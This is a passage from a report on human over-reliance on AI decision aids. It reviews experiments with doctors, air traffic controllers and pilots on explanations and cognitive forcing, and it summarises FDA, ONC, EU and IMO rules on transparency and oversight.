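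Both of the diversion assistant's reasons in the cabin fire are short, but "nearest runway closed" meets the condition and "best overall score" does not. A designer can check every explanation on a screen against this condition before paying for an experiment.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited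 more than others.

The best recent test with doctors found no advantage in having them analyse a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. The system then compared the two analyses and commented on the disagreements. Doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

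This does not refute the earlier result, because the researchers planted no errors and the system alone did at least as well as the doctors who used it. When advice is nearly always good, making people slower to accept it has little benefit. The trial did show that a doctor's answer can influence the system's, a problem that cognitive forcing research had mostly ignored. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly independent list 48% of the time if the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time otherwise. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI system anchoring on the doctor's answer. If so, the system may repeat a doctor's mistake in its second opinion.

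A fairly simple technical remedy for that is to have the software produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and keep it hidden until the doctor has answered. The extra time is harder to avoid. Doctors who followed the instructions and thought first took an average of 723 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the AI analysis first. An extra minute and a half is acceptable in a clinic, but in a cabin fire it would use up much of the time the crew have. Thinking first therefore suits routine decisions better than emergencies, unless the operator has formed a view before the advice arrives.

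### Lay participants, low stakes and planted errors

Most of the experiments behind the pessimistic findings used members of the public, and there is good reason to doubt that they represent professionals. Mishra's participants earned £2.50 for judging cars they were not going to buy. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists behaved significantly differently from lay people who had sorted paintings into artistic periods in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and mostly trusted their own judgment. They saw no explanations, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to them.

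Some professionals are less cautious. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they said they trusted them less. The study suggests that the type of task and the participants' specialisation may explain the contrast with the dermatologists. That seems plausible, because a dermatologist can examine the lesion directly instead of relying on a short case summary, as the nurses had to.

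The stakes are also low in studies of doctors, since nobody is harmed if a doctor misjudges a written case. A doctor responsible for a real patient might check more carefully, as the maze participants did when they had more to lose. But real clinics and control rooms also bring interruptions and fatigue, which would make people check less carefully. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The high rate of planted errors is a more serious limitation. Depending on the experiment, the system was wrong in a quarter of cases, 12 of 40, or three of six. A hospital would not keep a system that made so many mistakes for long, and current language models are much more accurate than the GPT-4 that the radiologists used. People using a system that errs once in 200 cases would see far fewer wrong recommendations, but they would probably catch a smaller share of them, because months of good advice would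 have made them comfortable relying on it. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish a fictitious product's credibility. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate the total harm but understate how likely an operator is to follow any particular mistake.

Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session, so they could not show whether people learn a system's weaknesses over months of use. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, although clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. Explanations might help a hospital's staff judge a product even if they do little for a single decision. But doctors do not always learn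 from experience. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although they could see recoveries that contradicted the classification. They did so even when the treatment had no effect on anyone, as members of the public had in earlier research.

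Several findings have now held up with professionals. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of radiologists, hospital clinicians and doctors trained in AI, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. Bansal's team found that explanations did not help lay people reject wrong advice. The same was true of Jabbour's clinicians and, when explanations were compared with a bare diagnosis, of Spitzer's radiologists. There is much less evidence from professionals for methods that reduce over-reliance. Explanations that are quick to check reduced it when people solved mazes, and thinking first reduced it when they assessed photographs of meals, but neither method has yet reduced it in a trial that gave professionals deliberately wrong advice.

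## What happens when controllers and pilots are shown the system's reasons?

Few experiments on explanations have involved professional controllers or pilots, and most of those are small. Seeing more of a system's reasons rarely made participants more willing to accept its advice, though it sometimes helped them work out what was wrong with it. But in the most direct cockpit test of this, most pilots in one group followed a flawed recommendation even though the display showed the criteria behind it.

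### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that propose instructions for aircraft. Procter and colleagues describe how controllers thought aloud while watching two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector.

Hawk follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time. Its display marks the "relevant" traffic for a chosen aircraft, meaning any that might come too close to it. Falcon optimises the plans of many aircraft together. It looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the traffic in the way and any traffic that restricts those aircraft in turn, then works out a joint plan for them all. Its display circles the relevant aircraft and draws the planned paths as lines. Both displays also list recent instructions.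 Hawk has no plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers could only infer one from this list.

Marking the relevant traffic let controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Without the marking, they might have noticed that Hawk was too cautious but not which aircraft had caused it.

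Hawk was generally easy to follow, but the display did not make every decision clear. In one case, Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why.

Falcon was harder to read because each of its plans depends on several others. If one aircraft turns only because a second has to climb to avoid a third, a controller must look at all three plans to judge the first. The controllers liked seeing complete plans, but one called the display "a lot to interpret".

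A transparent and safe agent can still lose controllers' trust if its work falls below their professional standards. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, explain that once British controllers have assured safety, they try to give few instructions and move traffic through quickly. Keeping an aircraft on assigned headings too long may not endanger it, but it creates extra work for the controller and the pilot. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

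This distrust is partly reasonable, since a system that solves easy problems clumsily may also do badly on hard ones. But clumsy advice can still be safe, and a controller who rejects it for its style may lose time she needs.

These are preliminary qualitative findings. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not compare the displays with one that gave no reasons. The controllers also watched traffic rather than handling it, so they could study the screen longer than they could on duty.

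Controllers already learn when to doubt their tools, mostly without explanations on the screen. Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at filtering them out. Another, who thought a tool was right 90% of the time, had learned where to be careful. Colleagues also share such tips, and shift teams differ in how they use the same tool. This knowledge resembles EASA's latent explainability, except that the controllers acquired much of it at work. Controllers can learn this way only if a tool makes mistakes often enough and in a regular enough pattern.

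### A learning agent and a fixed obstacle

Engineers can tell controllers which rules Hawk follows, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no written rules. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) try to explain such an agent's choices with bar charts. They trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning five degrees left or right or holding its heading at each step. The bars show how strongly a small change in each input would affect the value the agent assigns to its best action.

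When the aircraft was near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's position were tallest. As it approached its exit, the bar for the target became the tallest. No controllers tested the charts, though the charts seem to give a sensible account of the agent's priorities. A controller would learn from them only that the zone mattered, not why the agent turned left rather than right.

In the task that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the zone stays in the same place, so the agent could not learn how moving it would change the best route. A tall bar for the zone's position may therefore be weak evidence that the agent was steering to avoid it. Mehmeti's team plans to add counterfactual explanations, which would be easier to check.

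### Advice in a controller's own style

The European project MAHALO tested two ways to handle disagreements between controllers and software. One was to show controllers the software's reasons, and the other was to avoid disagreements by having the software imitate each controller. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data.

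Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading when two aircraft were converging. The proposals came in three styles:

- personal advice, based on how that controller had solved the same conflict before;
- group advice, based on the solutions of the controllers as a group;
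- optimised advice, which kept aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes and ignored the controllers' preferences.

The researchers also varied how much detail the display showed. The simplest version showed only a line for the new heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The most detailed version also had a text explanation that included the software's target separation.

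More detail had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less favourably to it. The style of the advice mattered, but not consistently. In Sweden, controllers agreed more with personal than group advice in one traffic situation, and more with personal than optimised advice in the other. In one of the Italian situations, controllers agreed more with optimised advice than with advice supposedly modelled on themselves. The personal models were probably poor copies, because the researchers had only six solutions to each conflict from each controller, and most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way.

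Controllers' usual safety margins explain more of the results. Some controllers prefer to keep aircraft much farther apart than the 5-mile minimum. In one Italian situation, the optimised advice aimed for 7.7 miles. When the display stated this target, the half of the controllers whose usual margins were closest to it typically kept the proposed separation, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. More generally, as the display gave more detail, controllers whose margins were similar to the software's tended to respond equally well or better, while the others tended to respond worse. These groups had only seven or nine people each, and Westin and colleagues compared many measures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

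Westin's team sensibly concludes that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision, which may mean that they accept less advice. A provider that judged its display only by how often controllers accepted the advice might remove the figure that let them see they disagreed with the software.

Another paper from the project, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, describes advice that matches the controller's style as "the right thing" and other advice as "a strange thing". These labels put too much trust in the controller's habits. Software that copies her style may also copy her mistakes, and she then loses the second opinion that made the advice useful. MAHALO's results cannot show how serious this risk is, because the project varied the style of the advice rather than whether it was right.

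### Three displays of one solution

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared a bare solution with two ways of explaining it. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, showed 21 experienced and student controllers solutions from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate flight paths and keeps mostly the best ones. Participants saw three displays:

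- a plain display with the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft;
- a heat map laid over the radar picture, with green where an aircraft could safely fly and red where paths would conflict, built from the paths the algorithm had tried;
- a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest point at which the solution would still work.

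Neither explanation made participants feel they understood the software better. In difficult conflicts, they rated their understanding of why it had proposed a solution at about 3.4 on a five-point scale, whichever display they saw. In interviews, all the experienced controllers preferred the plain display. Of the ten students asked which tool they would use, six chose the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

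The main reason was time, as participants studied each display for 30 to 60 seconds. In the earlier example of two converging airliners, a 30-second delay is enough to turn a safe pass into a loss of separation. This result fits EASA's preference for concise explanations under time pressure. The experiment probably understates the problem, because participants had one conflict to solve and no other traffic to manage.

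Controllers also worried about crowded screens. The heat map could hide important information on the radar, and the storyboard could take so much attention that a controller lost track of the rest of her sector. But some participants valued the heat map because it let them find their own solution, for example to avoid turbulence that wasn't in the algorithm's data. The heat map may be most useful as a planning aid that controllers open when they have time.

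As with Hawk, professional habits affected how controllers judged the advice. Experienced controllers often spread changes across several aircraft so that no single flight suffers too much, whereas the algorithm tended to change fewer flights. The controllers were unsure which criteria it used. Telling them in training that the software favours short routes and few turns might have helped them more than a map of everything it had tried.

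Students and experienced controllers also differed in how they handled disagreement with the software. The experienced controllers compared each proposal with their own and tended to assume theirs was better. Students were more open to the software's advice and more often doubted their own solution when it differed. A display that helps an experienced controller spot a poor proposal could therefore lead a student to abandon a good plan.

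### What the system is doing, why, and what comes next

Research on people who supervise robots is more encouraging. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sorts the information an operator needs into three levels. For the controller with the two airliners, they could be:

- what the system is doing or proposing, such as "turn the eastbound aircraft 20 degrees right";
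- why, such as "smallest turn that clears the northbound aircraft";
- what it expects to happen and how certain that is, such as "closest approach 5.9 miles if the turn starts now".

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans, and its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants made better decisions when the display added reasons, and better still when it added predictions. They did not take longer or report a higher workload.

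The agent in this experiment made mistakes because it had not considered facts the participants knew, such as the commander's intentions. The participants could therefore check its reasons against their own knowledge. This fits the account in which explanations work when people can check them and the check shows whether the system is right. The explanations in ARTIMATION mostly described the search for a solution, which gave controllers less to check.

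Too much detail can undo the benefit. Also in 2016, Julia Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy with advice from an agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the agent's reasons reduced automation bias and improved performance, but more detailed reasons increased the bias again and made performance worse.

A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency had promising effects on operators' awareness and performance, generally without adding to their workload. The aviation results conflict with this less than they seem to, because MAHALO and ARTIMATION mainly measured whether controllers liked, understood and accepted advice, whereas Mercado and Wright measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. Experienced controllers also start with a strong picture of the traffic and a preferred solution, so an explanation adds less.

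### A closed airport and a flawed recommendation

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether professionals noticed a flaw in the advice. They put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator with a diversion assistant on a tablet. All could see a table of nearby airports with details of weather, runways and fuel on arrival. One group had only this table. A second group also received up to three recommended airports once a problem arose, with coloured marks where an airport barely met or failed a criterion. A third saw coloured warnings throughout the flight but no recommendations, and a fourth saw warnings in normal flight and recommendations once a problem arose.

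In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking into account that many other flights would be diverting there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered nothing outside the table. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

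| What the pilots had | Pilots who were over-reliant |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous warnings | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous warnings, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The result is still troubling, because the pilots had learned about the assistant's limits beforehand and the scenario did not force them to hurry. Putting "traffic not considered" beside the recommended airport might work better than mentioning it in a briefing, but the experiment did not test this.

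The coloured warnings also misled some pilots by giving an accurate but minor fact too much weight. The assistant marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table mostly dismissed the wet runway as harmless or did not mention it. Many who saw it in red found the colour hard to ignore, even though they also considered the runway acceptable.

In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Recommendations alone saved no time compared with the plain table, partly because pilots had to verify them. Pilots who had used the assistant to follow conditions during normal flight often already had an airport in mind and treated the recommendation as confirmation. They decided about 80 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, although the difference could be due to chance. Continuous information may therefore give pilots the independent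 view that cognitive forcing is meant to produce, without delaying their decision in an emergency.

Pilots asked more about what the figures meant than about how the assistant worked. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know what the assistant took into account, for example whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that research on explanations often starts from the wrong question. Clear labels on the figures would be easy to provide and check, whatever kind of AI the assistant used.

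The pilots' federation IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association want AI systems to give pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how they selected them. Zhang's assistant came fairly close to this, since it could recommend three airports and marked the criteria they failed. Six of the eight pilots in the group with recommendations alone still overlooked the traffic. Pilots who are given several options still make the decision, but the same factor can be missing from all of them.

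### Newer cockpit assistants

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built an assistant that recommends alternate airports and makes it easier for pilots to question its recommendations. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, cites research in which crews took up to 20 minutes to choose an airport, enough time for an airliner at 450 knots to cover 150 nautical miles. The assistant proposes three airports and shows which factors it weighted most. Pilots can replace the third airport with their own preference to see how it compares, and they can check the source and age of the data.

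This comparison shows a sceptical crew why the assistant did not choose the airport they had in mind, which is what they are most likely to ask. The assistant also runs during normal flight, so pilots can learn how it behaves before they need it. Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the interface in workshops. Niermann and colleagues write that the assistant significantly reduces mental workload, but they give no figures and don't report a test with wrong recommendations.

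DLR has also compared levels of explanation in a separate pilot advisory system. Ternus (2024) gave one group more explanatory detail than another, and in the second session that group was more likely to feel it had enough information to trust the system appropriately. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, reports that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate. Helping pilots make that assessment is the right aim, but pilots who feel able to judge a system may still miss its errors. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know a recommendation's limits as well as its reasons.

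Two other trials could add evidence on decisions. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three simulated situations with and without a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. DLR (2025) recorded their eye movements, workload and decisions to learn how much information about the AI they needed to trust it. This comparison will measure the effect of the whole system but won't isolate the effect of its explanations.

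The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Stanford engineers tested a search-style assistant that quickly finds relevant information in an emergency. FlightGlobal reports that 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet with and without it, while the researchers used a simulator for failures too dangerous to try in the air. The results were still pending when Stanford University (2026) described the project in January. Zhang's pilots most valued quick access to scattered information, which this kind of tool is meant to provide. Its output could also be easier to check than a recommendation if it shows the passage it found.

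### Keeping the ability to disagree

All these displays depend on the reader still being able to recognise a bad solution. Some ARTIMATION participants feared that controllers who relied on such tools would become less vigilant and lose skills over time. The project did not measure this, and single sessions like those in the other aviation experiments can't show it either.

Research on older automation suggests which skills are most at risk. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They struggled more with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. These mental skills are closer to what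 a pilot or controller needs to judge AI advice.

Some systems could also make it impossible for controllers to return to working unaided. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* presents a digital controller that works as a team member rather than only an adviser. In simulations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, people working with it handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. If an employer planned staffing around that figure, a controller who correctly rejected the software's decisions might be left with more aircraft than one person can manage. An explanation would help her see the error, but she would also need spare capacity to act on it.

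Detailed explanations may be most useful in training, where no one has to decide within seconds. ARTIMATION participants thought the heat map and storyboard had more potential in training than on duty. The Bluebird developers reached a similar view in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. Their software lets controllers and instructors replay each conflict, see which strategy the agent selected and judge whether an expert would have done the same. The developers consider that much detail an unnecessary burden in routine operations.

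Two ARTIMATION participants warned that students who train with AI tools too early may copy the software's strategy before they develop their own. An instructor could have students solve each conflict unaided before replaying the software's solution, and could include some wrong solutions.

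## How do the duties work in medicine, at sea and in nuclear control rooms?

In American medicine, software that lets a clinician check its advice can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a system to be transparent if it is classified as high-risk. Shipping and nuclear power have few binding rules written for AI, so they rely mainly on older requirements for crews and control rooms.

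### A test that rewards software clinicians can check

Congress created the American exemption in 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software that gives clinicians advice is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
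2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out much medical AI, however clear its explanations are. A program that finds a suspicious spot on a scan is a device, but one that analyzes the radiologist's written report on the same scan may not be, because the FDA counts the report as medical information.

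For software that works from patient records, the fourth criterion often determines whether it counts as a medical device. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It meets the criterion because it identifies the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates when expected information is missing from the record. A doctor who doubts the list can check it against the guidelines.

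In another example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device because the doctor can't check the basis for its recommendation. The doctor has plenty of time, and the developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record, or how the training cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The program also doesn't show which variables most influenced its recommendation.

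This is close to Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful if it lets people verify the advice. The FDA doesn't exclude machine learning. It recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, however complex or proprietary it is, and that they present the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available where appropriate. A neural network whose advice matches no guideline or published study would still struggle to pass, because the doctor would have no outside source to check it against.

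The test's weakness is that it depends on what the software is intended to enable. Clinicians who can review the basis for advice may not do so, as the experiment with radiologists and GPT-4 suggests. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A developer that concludes its software meets all four criteria can sell it without prior FDA review, so a mistaken conclusion could go unnoticed for a long time.

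### Why urgent uses fail the test

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. An alarm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it displays every reason for the alert. Software that uses a radiologist's score to advise whether a suspected stroke patient should start a particular drug is also a device.

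Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version of this part of the guidance had attracted criticism. The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January, deleting references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion. It now considers urgency under the fourth. This is more logical, since an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but a doctor may not have time to check it.

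The boundary is still vague because the guidance doesn't specify a number of minutes or hours. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but the FDA would regulate it as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A day is long enough to read a guideline, so the FDA seems to be considering both how long a review would take and how quickly the clinician would have to act on the prediction.

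The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers a single answer. Such software normally fails the third criterion, which favours lists of options that leave the choice to the clinician. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That seems reasonable, because a longer list does not necessarily protect a doctor's judgement, and it failed to do so in the GPT-4 experiment.

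Failing the test brings the software under the FDA's device rules, but it does not give the clinician a better explanation. A nurse who hears a sepsis alarm may see no more reasons on the screen than before. The protection comes from the evidence of safety and effectiveness that the manufacturer may have to show the regulator. In effect, the FDA accepts the argument for validation over explanation when nobody has time to read an explanation. EASA faces the same conflict with a diversion assistant in a cabin fire, and its guidance does not resolve it as clearly. The FDA's solution is sound in principle, but it makes the quality of the manufacturer's evidence much more important.

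### What cleared devices disclose

In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The qualifier allows for a device that gives no reasons, as does "where applicable" in Article 13 of the AI Act.

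The principles are more specific about when and where people should receive information. They encourage manufacturers to use the device's screen as well as its manual, to give instructions at the stage of work where users need them, and to notify users of updates. A radiologist would then learn of a software change before relying on her knowledge of the old version. But the principles are voluntary, and a manufacturer can obtain clearance without following them.

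Public records contain little about whether manufacturers do. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, examined the summaries that accompany the FDA's decisions on AI devices. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for terms related to trustworthy AI, and excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence. Seven researchers then assessed the remaining 519 against six principles, including these three:

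| Principle | What counted as evidence | Summaries with evidence (of 519) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data, tests on varied equipment | 299 (57.6%) |
| Usability | Usability tests, clinician feedback, fit with clinical work | 136 (26.2%) |
| Explainability | Heat maps, highlighted regions or other reasons for an output | 18 (3.5%) |

These percentages probably make disclosure look more common than it is. If none of the excluded summaries contained such evidence, the shares for all 1,105 would be about 12% for usability and 1.6% for explainability. The standard for explainability was also low, since a heat map counted even if no one had tested whether it was faithful to the model. Much of the usability evidence only cited compliance with a general engineering standard, without describing how clinicians worked with the AI.

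The share of assessed summaries that included usability evidence also fell, from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. The mix of devices may have changed, so manufacturers have not necessarily become less careful. Salih and colleagues also acknowledge that a manufacturer may have done testing that does not appear in the summary, because the FDA also receives confidential material. But a hospital choosing between two products has to work from the public summary, which for most devices does not show whether clinicians understood the output.

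The FDA is considering how to assess devices built on generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and give varying answers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes a discussion paper from August 2026 that suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that some users might not recognise incorrect outputs. It is also considering accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians who used the device early on would then be among those expected to notice its mistakes.

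### A disclosure rule that ends in December

A separate federal rule covers predictive models in electronic health records, including some that the FDA does not regulate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, adopted it in 2023. Developers must make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply. These attributes include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data was used to train it, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. More than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to ONC's parent department, HHS (2023).

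ONC has repealed the requirement. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both end on 28 December 2026. ONC withdrew many of its other proposed cuts after public comment but kept this one.

ONC's main reason is that clinicians rarely opened the information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds that ONC thought compliance costs discouraged investment, and that ONC regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The health department expects the whole deregulatory package, most of which is unrelated to AI, to save about $1.55 billion.

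Low readership is weaker evidence than it seems. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers could display the attributes directly, put them in a deeper menu or link to them. A doctor treating a patient has little reason to follow a link to a description of training data. More doctors might have used the information if the display had shown one relevant fact beside the score, such as "not validated in patients under 18".

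Opponents of the repeal argue that doctors were never the main readers of the disclosures. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece written before the final rule, says that purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees needed a standard set of facts to compare products and audit them later. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The argument about committees is persuasive, but HHS presented the rule somewhat differently in 2023, saying it would let "clinical users" assess the algorithms behind their decisions. The rule seems to have done little to help them do that, although it may still have been worth keeping for the committees.

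The information reaches clinicians indirectly. If a committee learns that a developer trained a sepsis model only on adults, it can switch the model off in the children's ward without nurses there having to read the information themselves. Without the rule, the hospital has to request the same facts in its contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on them, while a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in innovation instead of lowering prices, so hospitals may pay the same and do more of the checking themselves.

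The FDA's test fills part of the gap. The agency's recommendations for the fourth criterion include describing a tool's inputs, training data and validation results, so a developer that wants to stay outside device regulation has a reason to keep disclosing them. But that incentive depends on the FDA noticing developers that claim the exemption without qualifying for it. ONC may address transparency again in its next set of rules, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though it has not committed to new requirements.

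### Medical devices under two European laws

European law has no exemption for software that clinicians can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an outside body must generally assess software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An AI device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act. If the kidney-failure program used AI, it would probably have to comply with both laws in Europe, although it would be exempt from device regulation in the United States.

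The device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account the intended users' training and the conditions in which they work. The instructions must use terms those users readily understand. The AI Act adds explicit duties to make outputs interpretable and to enable human oversight. A manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the same outside body assesses compliance with them. Until the AI Act's duties for products begin in August 2028, the device law applies without them.

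The two laws may not stay combined. The amended AI Act lets the Commission limit requirements that the device law already covers equally well. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the device law and moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act that contains aviation. Duties like those in Articles 13 and 14 would then apply to these devices only through device legislation. This would spare manufacturers some duplication, but the device law has no express equivalent of Article 13's duty to make outputs interpretable, so clinicians could lose that protection unless the Commission wrote it into the new rules.

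### When the navigator is ashore

Operators usually have more time at sea than in aviation. Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 15 knots while another approaches from its right, heading west at the same speed. Each is 3 nautical miles from the point where their courses cross, so they will meet in 12 minutes, four times as long as the two airliners had. Under the international collision regulations, the northbound ship must give way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead of the other. Its collision-avoidance software might turn it 40 degrees to the right to pass behind the other ship.

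The regulations also require a change of course to be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice. A series of five-degree turns could keep the ships apart but leave the other navigator unsure what the ship is doing. The software's behaviour therefore has to be understandable both to its operator and to the other navigator, who can see only the ship's movements.

A navigator on the bridge can look out of the window to check what the software has detected. If the ship has no crew, the person supervising it from a remote operations centre sees only what its cameras, radar and other sensors transmit, and the software may rely on the same sensors. If fog hides a fishing boat from the camera and waves hide it from the radar, the software will miss the boat and the supervisor will see a clear sea on the display.

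The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. The code sets goals and lets designers choose how to meet them. The draft is based on the principle that every such ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The owner must define the conditions in which the ship's automated functions can operate safely, much like an operational design domain. The remote centre must give its operators enough awareness of the ship and its surroundings to supervise and take over.

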